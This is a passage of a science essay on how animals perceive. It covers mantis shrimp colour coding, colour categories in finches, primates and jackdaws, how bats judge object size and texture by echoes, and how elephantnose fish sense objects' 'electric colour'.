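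A bird that compares all four of its cone types has a colour space with three dimensions, leaving out brightness. By the same count, an animal that compared twelve types could have eleven. According to Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of neural computations*, the discovery of the mantis shrimp's twelve receptor types led to speculation about a 12-dimensional colour space (counting brightness) and colours that people can't imagine. One reason for doubt was that so many comparisons might overload a small brain. Another was that they would add little information, because the light reflected by most natural objects changes gradually with wavelength, so receptors tuned to neighbouring wavelengths respond in largely the same way. Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, cite calculations that about four receptor types can capture almost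 all the colour information available between 300 and 700 nanometres.

Thoen, How and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, tested how well the mantis shrimp *Haptosquilla trispinosa* distinguishes colours. Each animal saw two optical fibres emitting different colours and received food for grabbing the one with the colour it had learned. The researchers then made the other colour more and more similar to the learned one. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, they trained between four and seven animals to recognise ten colours and tested them with lights that differed from those colours by 5 to 100 nanometres.

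Mantis shrimp chose correctly up to 80% of the time when the wavelengths were 50 to 100 nanometres apart. Below 25 nanometres, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, put the smallest difference they could detect at 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the part of the spectrum, compared with 1 to 8 nanometres for people, 3 to 20 for goldfish and 5 to 20 for honeybees. Mapping Ignorance's *Mantis shrimps (part 2)* (2014) reports that a model in which the brain compares pairs of receptors predicted performance almost ten times better than the animals achieved.

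With so few animals, the exact thresholds are uncertain. The animals also made mistakes with very different colours, so they may not always have been paying attention. An animal that ignored the colours and guessed on 40% of trials would score only 80% on the easiest pairs, and 68% on pairs where it would score 80% if it were always attentive. Inattention could therefore make its colour vision seem coarser than it is. But inattention alone could not bring the score for an easily visible difference down to 50%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the animals and the model.

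### Recognising colours without comparing receptors

Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimp recognise colours directly from the responses of their receptors, without the comparisons used in opponent coding. Researchers have called this a barcode or binning system. Zaidi and colleagues describe its simplest form, in which the colour an animal perceives depends only on which receptor type responds most.

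Suppose a light makes two neighbouring receptor types respond with 60 and 40 units, and a light of slightly longer wavelength makes them respond with 55 and 45. An opponent system could detect the fall in the ratio between the responses, from 1.5 to about 1.2. The simplest binning system would treat both lights as the same colour, because the first receptor type responds most to each. The animal could still separate colour from brightness, because making a light brighter doesn't change which receptor type responds most. Twelve types spread evenly from 300 to 720 nanometres would divide the spectrum into bins about 35 nanometres wide, which would be roughly in line with the coarse discrimination Thoen and colleagues found.

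Such a system would need little processing, which might suit a small-brained animal that has to strike quickly. But this was a conjecture about the brain based on the animals' behaviour. Justin Marshall, who led the study, suggested in Yong (2014), *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, that the animals might match the whole pattern of twelve responses against something like a look-up table. He told Yong that he didn't know what they actually do.

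Primates may do something similar at a later stage. After signals from a macaque's three receptor types are compared, part of its visual cortex has cells that each respond to a narrow range of colours, much as a mantis shrimp's receptors do. Zaidi and colleagues simulated 279 of these cells and took the colour seen to be the one that the most responsive cell was tuned to. This method identified 45 test colours fairly accurately, and averaging the responses of cells tuned to the same colour improved the result.

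### Later tests of the binning idea

Binning predicts that pale colours should be hard to tell from grey, because both make many receptor types respond in similar proportions. In an experiment published in 1996, peacock mantis shrimp failed to distinguish pale blue from grey, which seemed to fit this prediction. Streets and colleagues tested it more widely in *Haptosquilla*. They attached coloured filters to small cable ties, put food in the ends, and trained each animal to pull one colour into its burrow. The tests used clean ties without food, and the animal had to pick out its colour from greys, as von Frisch's bees did.

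Mantis shrimp learned to distinguish red, orange, green and blue from grey, whether the colours were strong or pale. They did significantly better with pale red and pale blue than with the strong versions. This counts against the idea that they rely on binning alone, but Streets and colleagues concluded that they still didn't know how mantis shrimp process colour.

They also found a possible reason for the 1996 failure. In a second experiment, *Haptosquilla* could tell strong colours from grey during their first ten weeks in an indoor aquarium, but not during the next ten. The researchers suspect that artificial light had changed the pigments in the animals' eyes, as it can in cichlids. Light may not be the only cause, because the animals also took part less often as time went on, and their diet may have lacked the compounds they need to make the red filters in their eyes. The peacock mantis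 shrimp in the 1996 experiment had come from a dealer, had spent an unknown time in captivity and lived in a windowless room, so their failure may not be good evidence about mantis shrimp in the sea.

Wang and Marshall then found the first direct behavioural evidence of opponent coding. They trained each freshly caught *Haptosquilla* to choose a blue, green or red cable tie over two grey ones, then covered the tank with a filter of the same colour as the tie. Under a red filter, for example, the red and grey ties all reflect mainly red light, so a brain that registered only the most active receptor should confuse them, but one that compared receptors could still tell them apart.

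Guessing would give a score of 33%. Animals trained on red scored 75% in natural light and 74% under the red filter, and those trained on green scored 71% and 76%. Animals trained on blue dropped from 76% to 40%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Wang and Marshall calculated that the blue and grey ties differed very little under the blue filter. They also mention that blue is a mating signal in this species, so the animals may be reluctant to treat it as a sign of food.

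This is good evidence against the simplest form of binning, though the samples were again small. The researchers trained 69 animals for the main experiment but analysed only 20, including four trained on blue. The two theories are also not sharply distinct, because a brain that matches the whole pattern of twelve responses against a look-up table already uses their relative sizes, so it might pass this test too. Wang and Marshall propose that mantis shrimp combine the two methods, first comparing receptors within each row and then sorting the results into coarse categories.

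### How many dimensions?

Thoen's results hint at how many comparisons the animals make. Like bees, most animals distinguish wavelengths best where two receptor types overlap, so a graph of the smallest detectable difference dips at each overlap. The graph has one dip for dichromats, two for trichromats and three for tetrachromats. Mantis shrimp have eight receptor types for wavelengths above 400 nanometres, which would give seven dips if the brain compared each type with its neighbours, but Thoen's graph has only four. Wang and Marshall suggest that the brain compares the two receptor types within each of the four colour rows, producing one dip per row.

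If they are right, these eight receptor types give the brain only four comparisons, and so at most four dimensions of colour apart from ultraviolet. Comparing all eight could give seven dimensions. Pure binning would give eight categories and no way of telling which were more similar. The same eye could produce any of these three colour spaces, so the number of receptor types limits how many dimensions a similarity space can have but doesn't determine the number. Wang and Marshall also cite a study of a butterfly that has eight receptor types but tetrachromatic colour vision.

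Counting pigments is no better a guide to colour vision. Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, studied a Caribbean mantis shrimp whose eyes contain 33 opsin transcripts, the copies of genes from which cells make opsins. Of the 17 opsins they tested, three absorb best at about 600 nanometres or beyond. A single layer of the eye often contains several opsins, so the animal has many more opsins than types of colour receptor. Filters above each layer also change which wavelengths it responds to.

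A colour difference that a mantis shrimp can detect may not matter much to it. *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* found that the animals relied on shape to recognise an object they had learned. They may pay closer attention to colour in one another, since many species display coloured spots when they fight or court. Tom Cronin, who studies mantis shrimp vision, suggested to Yong that the animals might judge the colours of a mate more finely than those of food. Thoen, Streets and Wang all rewarded their animals with food, so their experiments can't show whether he is right.

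## Whether animals divide colours into categories

People see bands of colour in a rainbow, although the wavelength changes smoothly across it. If other animals also divide colours into categories, colours on either side of a boundary look less alike to them, and colours within a category more alike, than they would without the categories. Two species with the same receptors could then differ in which colours they see as similar because their boundaries are in different places.

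An animal that responds in the same way to several colours doesn't necessarily have a category for them. Dyer and Garcia's bees treated two similar colours as equivalent until a reward depended on the difference. Categorical perception means more than this. An animal perceives categorically if it tells two stimuli apart better across a category boundary than within a category, when the physical or modelled distance between them is the same. Psychologists first described this in the way people hear speech sounds.

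Biologists use two tests to find out whether an animal divides colours into categories. A labelling test compares the colour at one end of a range with each of the others in turn. If the animal has categories, it should abruptly start treating the two colours as different, and the jump should come at the same place when the test starts from the other end. A discrimination test then uses pairs of colours that are all equally far apart, and the animal should find pairs that straddle the suspected boundary easier to tell apart than the rest. People can label colours by naming them, but animals can't, so biologists treat an abrupt improvement in telling colours apart as a change of label. Both tests therefore measure discrimination, which makes them less independent than they sound.

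### Orange and red in zebra finches

Male zebra finches' beaks range from light orange to dark red. Redder males tend to have stronger immune responses, and females prefer them. Caves, Green and colleagues (*Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, 2018) tested whether females see this range as continuous. They used eight coloured papers that matched the beaks, from red (colour 1) to orange (colour 8). The papers were roughly evenly spaced according to the receptor-noise model, with neighbouring papers about 3.6 units apart on average.

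The researchers covered wells in a feeding tray with discs made of two paper halves glued together. Two of the six discs in each trial had halves of different colours and hid millet seeds. The other four were plain, two in each colour, and hid nothing. A bird passed if she flipped both two-coloured discs before any plain one, which would happen by chance in one trial out of 15 (2/6 × 1/5). She could do this reliably only if the two halves looked different to her. The birds learned the rule with colours 1 and 8, so the training didn't teach them where to put a boundary between those extremes.

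The 26 females completed about 6,300 trials. Their success increased most sharply between colours 5 and 6, whether the researchers started from colour 1 or colour 8. Birds were 31% more likely to pass when colour 1 was paired with 6 than with 5, and 34% more likely when colour 8 was paired with 5 than with 6. In the discrimination test, with pairs two steps apart, the pass rate was 26 percentage points higher for pairs that crossed the boundary between colours 5 and 6. Crossing it helped as much as adding 10.5 units of colour distance, or about three ordinary steps.

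Brightness complicates this result. Real beaks differ in brightness as well as hue, so the coloured papers did too, and the difference in brightness between neighbouring papers was much larger near the boundary. Trevor Price and colleagues later pointed out that brightness alone predicted the birds' choices fairly well, but it doesn't predict all of them. Colours 4 and 6 differed in brightness about as much as colours 6 and 8, but the birds told the first pair apart much more often. Colours 5 and 7 differed in brightness about twice as much as 4 and 6, but the birds told both pairs apart equally well.

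### Is the boundary for choosing mates?

If the boundary evolved to help females judge males, a related species without red or orange beaks might lack it. Caves, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, gave the same papers to ten female Bengalese finches, which are black, brown and white. The birds' success rose most between colours 3 and 4 when the series started from colour 1, but between colours 6 and 5 when it started from colour 8. Because the largest rise was not in the same place in both directions, the labelling test gave no evidence of a boundary.

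Bengalese finches seemed to rely on the size of the difference in hue and brightness. The researchers used a second set of colours, in which hue and brightness varied more independently, to work out how much each mattered to each species. They then predicted how well the birds would do with the original set. For Bengalese finches, the predictions explained 79% of the variation among pairs that crossed the 5–6 boundary and 64% among pairs that didn't. For zebra finches, they explained 92% and 19%. Zebra finches did worse than predicted with most pairs inside a category and better with nearly all pairs that crossed the boundary.

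The smaller number of Bengalese finches doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers drew ten zebra finches at random from the original 26, the step from 5 to 6 was still the largest in 994 of 1,000 draws. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring colours. Even in zebra finches, a statistical comparison favoured a category boundary over brightness by only 60% to 40%.

The local-tuning view predicts this kind of difference, because the two species probably have very similar receptors but use different signals. However, Caves and colleagues caution that the comparison covers only two species. The species also differ in other ways, and a single comparison can't show which difference matters. Upbringing may matter, since of the two, only zebra finches grow up seeing orange and red beaks. Zebra finches raised by parents with altered beak colours respond differently to beak colour, though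 it isn't clear whether their perception changes or only their preferences. Raising Bengalese finches among orange and red beaks would help to separate the effects of inheritance and experience.

Zebra finches also have a category boundary in the blue–green range, which has no known role in their signalling. In *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges*, Zipple, Caves and colleagues (2019) retrained 17 of the females with seven equally bright colours from blue to green. The labelling test suggested boundaries between colours 2 and 3 and between colours 4 and 5, but the discrimination test confirmed only the first. Crossing that boundary added 29 percentage points to the pass rate, compared with 20 for the next most important step. In the orange–red range, the corresponding figures were 25 and 12.

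Mate choice therefore can't explain why zebra finches have colour boundaries, though it might explain why the orange–red one is sharper. Zipple and colleagues offer two other explanations for the sharpness. The orange–red papers differed in brightness, which gave the birds an extra cue, and natural objects on land vary more in the long wavelengths they reflect than in the short ones. Finding food might also matter. *The carotenoid redshift*, a paper on the pigments behind many yellow, orange and red signals, suggests that selection could favour fine discrimination of these hues in animals that eat fruit as well as in those choosing mates.

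The mate-choice explanation also lacks a direct test, because none of these experiments let females choose between males whose beak colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary. If the boundary matters for mating, a female should care more about the difference between colours 5 and 6 than about an equal difference between two reds.

### Pigeons and baboons in matching tasks

A matching task can show where an animal switches from one group of colours to another. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1971 experiment in which the psychologists Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colours to one of three samples. They then showed the pigeons new colours and noted where the birds switched from one sample to the next.

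An animal that simply matches each colour to the nearest training colour should switch its choice about halfway between two training colours. If these were 500 and 560 nanometres, it might switch at 530, and moving them to 520 and 580 should move the switch to 550. Wright and Cumming found that pigeons' switching points hardly moved when the training colours changed, and took this as evidence that pigeons divide colours into categories.

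The matching pigeons may have switched where they did because they discriminate wavelengths better there. *The Colour Vision of the Pigeon* reports that pigeons discriminate wavelengths best near 460, 530 and 595 nanometres, and the last two are close to the switching points. Equal steps in wavelength look larger to a pigeon there, so the switching points could be false boundaries, like the one in the earlier example of six colours from green to blue.

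Old World monkeys have almost the same cones as people but no colour words, so they are well suited to testing whether colour categories come from the eye or from language. A 1979 experiment seemed to show that macaques had human-like categories, but the colours it used made comparisons between categories easier than comparisons within a category.

A 2006 experiment compared eight baboons with eight people, using colours evenly spaced on a scale designed for human vision. Both groups learned to match a green to itself and a blue to itself, then matched ten intermediate colours to one or the other. Every person switched from green to blue near the middle of the range. The baboons matched colours close to the original green or blue correctly but seemed to guess in between. A model with two boundaries, one near each training colour, fitted all eight baboons' choices better than a model with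 a single boundary.

The baboons clearly didn't show a shared blue–green boundary, but the task may exaggerate the difference between the species. A person who always picks the more similar option would switch near the middle even without a category. The baboons had little reason to choose carefully, because they received food on 80% of the intermediate trials whatever they chose.

### Macaques and an uneven colour space

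*The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested macaques with colours from the whole hue circle. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 hues, evenly spaced in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. In each trial, a monkey saw one colour, waited for less than a second, and then chose one of four options by looking at it. One option was always an exact match, and only that choice earned a reward, so a monkey never earned one for an error that fitted a category.

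Colour categories show up in the errors monkeys make when remembering colours. If a monkey has a category centred on teal, it should remember nearby colours as closer to teal than they were. A standard analysis of the monkeys' combined data found two such centres, one peach and one teal. Similar experiments with people find about four: pink, orange, green and blue.

But errors can lean towards teal even if the monkey has no colour categories. The colours around teal may look more alike to a monkey than CIELUV implies. A colour at the edge of this region would then have more lookalikes on the teal side than on the other, so more of the monkey's mistakes would fall on that side.

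The two causes differ in how often the monkey would mistake each of two neighbouring colours for the other. If teal is the centre of a category, the monkey might mistake the colour further from teal for the nearer one on 12% of trials, but make the opposite mistake on only 4%. If the two colours are just closer together than they should be, it might make each mistake on 8% of trials. The correction for favourite colours described earlier would hide this difference, because it combines the errors in both directions.

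Garside and colleagues built a model of each explanation. Both models use a bell-shaped curve to describe how similar each colour is to the others. In the category model, the curve keeps its width but its peak can shift away from the colour the monkey saw. In the uneven-space model, the peak stays on that colour but the distances between neighbouring colours can change, which makes the curve broad and lopsided in some places. Each model has 66 adjustable numbers, so neither can fit the data better just by having more of them.

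The uneven-space model fitted the monkeys' combined data better than the category model did, including in all 100 repeats with resampled trials. When the researchers reanalysed data from people, the category model fitted better, although there were also signs of uneven spacing. The analysis therefore detected no categories that the monkeys had in common. The monkeys still confused neighbouring hues more than distant ones, so macaques and people seem to share the order of hues around the circle but not its divisions. This supports the shared-structure view only weakly, because a common order could come from having nearly the same cones.

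One monkey also had a category of its own, centred on pea green. Its errors there were lopsided in the way expected of a category, which suggests that the method can find categories when they exist. But this evidence comes from only one region of the colour circle, and the uneven-space model still fitted the animal's data better overall. The monkey also had a small blind area caused by damage to its visual cortex, though the researchers showed the colours outside that area.

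The finches' task also can't separate a category from an uneven colour space, because it shows how often two colours look different but not which one a bird would mistake for the other. The triggerfish experiments showed that the receptor-noise model can be badly wrong about the spacing between colours. The Bengalese finches provide some evidence against unevenness caused by receptors that both species share, because it should have appeared in both.

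### Receptors, experience and language

The finches' boundary may depend partly on their colour receptors. Zebra finches with more pigment in the oil droplets of their cones were better at telling apart colours on opposite sides of the orange–red boundary, but not colours within the same category. However, Caves and colleagues report that the pigment accounted for less than 20% of the differences between birds.

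Two jackdaws seemed to provide a clearer case of shared categories without language, but the screen used to test them may have produced those categories. In *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli*, Apostel, Panichello and colleagues (2023) had the birds remember colours and find them on a wheel of 64. One bird's choices drifted towards six colours and the other's towards seven, and the two sets were much the same. But the colours came from an ordinary screen and were unevenly spaced in wavelength. In *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance*, Lingstädt, Apostel and Rose (2025) found that two jackdaws had most trouble telling such colours apart when their wavelengths were similar, so the uneven spacing could explain the shared categories. Apostel and colleagues reply that the screen can't explain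 why the drift grew when the birds had more to remember. But it may be able to, because noisier memories would also produce larger errors when colours are unevenly spaced.

Experience with useful colours might create categories. In the conference report *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) describe two macaques that spent nine years learning the colours and shapes of twelve objects. The objects came in six hues, each in a lighter and a darker version. In a matching task with 83 colours, the macaques' errors were biased towards four to six colours, compared with two in monkeys without this training. These colours differed between the two animals, although both had learned the same objects. Tests of whether the biases reflected categories or uneven spacing between colours were inconclusive. The extra biases suggest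 that experience matters, but two monkeys are too few to establish that it creates true categories.

Garside and colleagues think language is a plausible reason why people agree on their colour categories. An individual monkey can form its own category, but words and shared customs could lead a whole group to the same categories. If the finches' boundaries are real categories, language can't be the only way to reach agreement, because the finches shared them without words. Human babies seem to divide colours into categories before they can talk. Garside and colleagues object that the babies tested were at least several months old and had already been exposed to plenty of their culture. If that exposure explains the babies' categories, then experience is important rather than the use of colour words.

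Even in people, colour words don't completely fix the boundaries between colour categories. Aizenman and colleagues turned the pigeons' matching task into a virtual-reality game in which 20 people struck approaching cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better. The hues were equally easy to tell apart. When the researchers shifted the range of hues towards blue or green, the players' blue–green border moved part of the way with it. The border between pink and purple moved too, and in a later experiment the same partial shift appeared in a range of hues with no category boundary. With about a second for each choice, the players seemed to rely more on the colours they had just seen than on a fixed division between blue and green.

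## Objects perceived through echoes and electric fields

Some animals can tell where an object is, how big it is and whether they can pass through it in complete darkness. Echolocating bats call and listen for echoes, while weakly electric fish surround themselves with an electric field and sense how objects distort it. Both senses respond to properties that eyes hardly register, so studying them is a good way to find out whether very different senses sort objects alike.

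### What an echo carries

Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in air, and an echo has to cover the distance to the object twice:

distance = speed of sound × delay / 2

An echo that arrives 7.5 milliseconds after the call therefore comes from an object about 1.3 metres away.

A wide object sends echoes back from a wider range of directions than a narrow one at the same distance. This spread of directions is the sonar aperture, and it corresponds to the angle that an object takes up in an eye's view. Combined with distance, it gives the object's width:

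width = 2 × distance × tan(aperture / 2)

At a distance of 2.04 metres, an object that spans 23 degrees is about 83 centimetres wide, and one that spans 34 degrees is about 125 centimetres wide. The eye registers the angle directly but has to infer the distance. Bats' hearing provides both, as Heinrich and Wiegrebe (2013) explain in *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, so bats should have what they need to work out an object's width.

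Heinrich and Wiegrebe tested whether bats take distance into account when judging an object's width. They simulated objects with loudspeakers that played a bat's own calls back to it as echoes. They trained bats to choose an object spanning 23 degrees over one spanning 34, with both 2.04 metres away. They then moved the first object further away and the second closer, until the object with the smaller angle was almost twice as wide as the other. All three bats still chose the smaller angle, although a separate test confirmed that they could hear differences in distance.

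In training, the object with the smaller angle also had the smaller width, so the bats could have used either property, but they used the angle. Heinrich and Wiegrebe suggest that bats may judge true width only for familiar objects, or may rely on other senses at some distances.

Loudness is harder to interpret because an object returns a louder echo if it is larger, closer, made of harder material or turned to face the bat. The bat can allow for the loudness of its own call and for the distance, but it can't separate the effects of size, shape, orientation and material from loudness alone.

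The spectrum of an echo, meaning its strength at each frequency, depends partly on the object's fine structure. If an object has two equally reflective surfaces, one 2 millimetres behind the other, sound from the rear surface travels 4 millimetres further. That is half a wavelength at 42.5 kilohertz, so the two reflections cancel at that frequency. With a 3-millimetre gap, they cancel at about 28 kilohertz. Rough surfaces have many such gaps, and bats may use the resulting pattern to tell a textured ball from a smooth one.

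### Recognising an object at a different size

If an object grows by half in every direction, the reflections from its parts arrive 1.5 times as far apart because the object is deeper. Each reflection also gets stronger by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, because the surfaces are larger. A bat that simply compared the new echo with the one it remembered would find a poor match.

In *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether bats recognise an object at different sizes. They made two virtual objects, each with 12 reflections at irregular intervals. Their echoes had nearly the same loudness and spectrum, so a bat had to use the timing and strength of the individual reflections to tell them apart. Three of five bats learned to crawl one way for the first object and the other way for the second. The researchers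 then added trials with both objects at four other sizes, from 0.67 to 1.5 times the original. They rewarded the bat on these trials whichever way it went, so that the rewards couldn't teach it the answer.

One bat classified each of the eight scaled objects correctly more often than chance. Another did so for six and the third for only three. The researchers wrote a program that simulated the bat's ear and assigned each scaled echo to whichever original it resembled more closely, point by point. The program couldn't classify the scaled objects reliably, and even the weakest bat did considerably better. Three bats is a small sample, but their success suggests that they treat an object and its enlargement as alike even though the raw echoes differ.

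Firzlaff and colleagues also looked for nerve cells that could explain this ability. They played echoes to four anaesthetised bats, varying loudness and duration separately, and recorded from 109 sites in the part of the brain that processes sound. At 62 sites, the response depended on loudness alone for at least one of the objects. At 14, it was strongest when loudness and duration rose together, as they do when an object gets bigger.

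A size-independent memory of an object would require the second group, but the evidence for that group is weak. The researchers tested each site with two objects at the 5% significance level, so about 10 sites could have qualified by chance. Only one site qualified for both objects.

### The walls that bats flew into

The same link between size and loudness can cause bats to fly into walls. In an experiment described in Tel Aviv University's *Why Do Bats Fly into Walls?* (2020), researchers released dozens of bats in a corridor blocked with objects of various sizes and materials. The bats flew straight into large sponge walls, which return only a weak echo.

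Danilovich, Shalev and colleagues (2020), in *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus*, report that the bats' calls showed they had detected the wall, so its echo was not too faint to hear. The researchers then varied the objects' width and echo strength, and concluded that bats perceive an object properly only if these two cues match as they usually do in nature, where larger objects return stronger echoes.

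A bat therefore treats something as an obstacle only when the loudness of its echo matches its width. The bat notices the sponge wall but doesn't treat it as an obstacle, because its echo is too weak for something so wide. The sponge wall affects the bat's flight more like an open corridor than like an equally wide wall with a strong echo.

These flights don't show how the bat perceived the wall. It might have perceived nothing solid, or perceived something and mistaken it for something it could fly through. Danilovich and colleagues call the error a misperception, but a bat that perceived the wall accurately could also have hit it by making a mistaken decision.

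When the researchers repeated the experiment with pups, the pups didn't fly into the walls. Adults could also learn new combinations of width and echo loudness. The adults' expectation therefore seems to come from experience. It presumably serves them well among trees and rocks, where wide objects with very weak echoes must be rare, but it misleads them when a wall is made of sponge.

This also weakens a claim by Firzlaff and colleagues that the brain's way of allowing for size was "hard wired", which they based on the fact that the bats they recorded from had never been trained with the virtual objects. Those bats had still heard echoes from other things all their lives, and could have learned from them that larger objects return louder and longer echoes, much as the adult bats in the corridor had apparently learned to expect strong echoes from wide objects. If so, bats inherit a readiness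 to learn which cues go together, as in the objection to Quine.

### Where sonar and sight disagree

A sponge wall and an open corridor look very different to a person, but an adult bat flies towards both in the same way. A simpler example is two balls that differ only in paint colour, which return nearly the same echo if the paints have the same texture and thickness.

The reverse happens with glass. A clean pane can look like empty air to a person, who may walk into it, but a bat approaching it straight on receives a strong echo. The Tel Aviv researchers compared their bats to people who bump into glass.

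Sound can also reveal structure hidden from the eye. In *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations* (Teshima, Mogi and colleagues, 2024), bats learned to approach a plastic dome with a hole at the front and another at the back. The researchers then offered them a choice between this dome and one with its back half missing. The two looked much the same from the front, where the bats started, and a filter removed most of the light visible to bats. All three bats tested chose the complete dome in every one of their 15 trials.

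Simulated echoes suggest how they did it. The front of the dome returned one echo after about 1.2 milliseconds. Some sound also entered through the front hole, bounced off the inside of the rear wall and came back about a millisecond later. This second echo was prominent for the complete dome but not for the one without a back.

When the two domes differed only in whether the rear hole was open or plugged, the bats chose the original 55.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The domes were nearly interchangeable to the bats, at least from the front, although a person looking from behind would see the difference at once. When the alternative was a smooth version of the rough dome, the bats averaged 68%, but two of the five tested reached 93% and 80%, so individuals may differ in how much attention they pay to texture.

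### How a fish makes an electric image

The ability to sense objects with weak electric fields evolved twice in fish, once in South America and once in Africa. The African elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, is the best studied for object recognition. It lives in murky rivers and lakes and hunts at night for small invertebrates buried in the mud. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory-motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how its electric sense works.

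An organ in the fish's tail, made of modified muscle cells, produces an electric pulse that lasts about 0.4 milliseconds and has a positive phase followed by a negative one. The pulse drives a current through the water and creates an electric field around the fish's whole body.

A nearby object distorts the field if it conducts electricity better or worse than the water. Metal conducts better, so current flows towards it, and the pulse gets stronger at the patch of skin facing it and weaker in a ring around that patch. Plastic conducts worse, so current flows around it, and the pulse gets weaker at the facing patch and stronger in the ring. This pattern of changes on the skin is called the electric image.

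Receptors in the fish's skin measure the changes in the electric field. They are most densely packed on the head and on a movable extension of the chin, which the fish sweeps over the bottom as it looks for food. No lens focuses the image, so it is always blurred, and its shape depends on which part of the body it falls on. The sense works only up to about one body length away.

### Distance and shape

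A strong electric image could come from a small object close by or a large one further off. The fish can separate the two because distance also blurs the image's edges. As Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023) explain in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, the useful quantity is a ratio:

distance cue = steepest slope of the image / its greatest amplitude

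Suppose two objects each change the pulse by 10 units at the centre of their images. If the steepest slope is 5 units per centimetre for the first and 2 for the second, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, and the second object is further away.

The rule fails for spheres, whose curved surfaces produce smaller ratios than other objects at the same distance. Fish therefore often judge spheres to be further away than they are, so a sphere can seem as far away as a more distant cube. Fish trained for a long time with various objects stopped making this mistake, perhaps because they had learned to recognise spheres and correct for them.

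Shapes are difficult to recognise because no measurement of a single electric image identifies them. The same cube casts a steeper image on a fish's flat side than on its curved head. Skeels and colleagues tested whether fish overcome this by moving past the object, which makes the image shift and change.

Researchers trained six fish to choose a sausage-shaped piece of aluminium over a cube or a sphere of similar volume. During training, barriers in front of the objects stood 15.9 centimetres apart. In the tests, they narrowed this gap in steps to 6.3 centimetres, which left the fish less room to move in front of the objects. In the trials they timed, success fell from about 94% at the widest setting to 71% at the narrowest, and the average time a fish took to choose rose from 7 seconds to 26.

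This supports the idea that fish use movement to perceive shape. However, the researchers inferred from the lack of space that the fish lost information, and they did not measure the changing images. A narrow gap could also have made the task harder in other ways, such as by making it awkward to turn. The lights were on, but vision is unlikely to explain the results, because the fish's eyesight is too coarse for fine detail and a narrower gap would not have hidden the objects from a fish looking straight at them.

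Movement may also help animals judge distance. *Motion parallax for object localization in electric fields* describes how the peak of an electric image shifts across a line of sensors. How far it shifts depends on how close the object is, much as nearby trees seem to move past a train window faster than distant hills.

### Resistance, capacitance and electric colour

Electric images also depend on what an object is made of. An object's resistance, which is how strongly it opposes a current, affects only the amplitude of the fish's pulse. Its capacitance, which is its ability to store charge, also changes the pulse's waveform. Living things have capacitance because their cell membranes store charge, while stones and sand have hardly any, so a change in waveform is a good sign that something is alive.

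In *Discrimination of objects through electrolocation in the weakly electric fish, Gnathonemus petersii*, von der Emde (1990) trained fish to tell apart objects that differed only electrically. Each object was a plastic tube with carbon ends, wired to a circuit outside the tank. Changing the circuit changed the object's resistance or capacitance but not its appearance.

In *Perception of electric properties of objects in electrolocating weakly electric fish*, von der Emde and Ronacher (1994) used such objects to map part of the fish's similarity space. Three fish learned to choose one object over another that produced the same amplitude but a different waveform. The researchers then offered pairs of new objects, without reward, and took the fish's choices as a measure of how similar each new object was to the one they had learned to choose.

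The fish took account of both amplitude and waveform, trading one off against the other, although only waveform had mattered in training. The learned object had an amplitude of about 190 millivolts and a waveform whose positive phase was 0.42 times as large as its negative phase. The fish were as likely to choose an object with the same waveform but an amplitude of 229 millivolts as one with the same amplitude but a waveform ratio of 0.50, so to the fish these two objects were equally unlike the learned one.

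The researchers also asked how the two differences combine when an object differs in both. If a is the difference in amplitude and b the difference in waveform, the total is

c = (aʳ + bʳ)^(1/r)

The best value of r for the fish was 0.98, close to the value of 1 that gives city-block distance and far from the 2 that gives straight-line distance. Von der Emde and Ronacher suggest a reason based on the psychologist Roger Shepard's theory, which predicts city-block distance when the two dimensions correspond to separate properties in the world. Waveform separates living from non-living things regardless of amplitude. However, bees' colour space also fits city-block distance, and its axes have no such obvious meaning.

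Both the amplitude change and the waveform change shrink as an object gets further away, so neither is enough to identify it. Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, propose that the fish use the ratio between them:

electric colour = change in waveform / change in amplitude

An object's electric colour is the ratio of the change it causes in the waveform of the fish's electric signal to the change it causes in the amplitude. If a larva changes the waveform by 20% and the amplitude by 10% at close range, and by 8% and 4% from further away, its electric colour is 2 at both distances. The fish has one type of receptor that responds to amplitude and another that responds to both amplitude and waveform. Its brain has to subtract one signal from the other to isolate the waveform, which resembles opponent coding in colour vision.

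The researchers measured how animals and plants changed the electric pulse near an anaesthetised fish's skin. Five groups had distinct electric colours: electric fish, other fish, water plants, chironomid midge larvae and other insect larvae. The colours stayed nearly the same when the object's size or distance changed, or when the researchers measured at the side of the head instead of the chin. Chironomid larvae are this fish's main food.

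To test whether fish use electric colour to recognise food, the researchers offered them electronic components about 2 millimetres long, which lacked the smell and faint electric signals of real larvae. Five fish sucked up 93–100% of the real chironomid larvae they found and 60–75% of the capacitors that matched the larvae's electric colour. They took only 25–38% of the resistors, which had the electric colour of the other insect larvae because of their casings. They rejected every piece of plastic or carbon, which changed only the amplitude.

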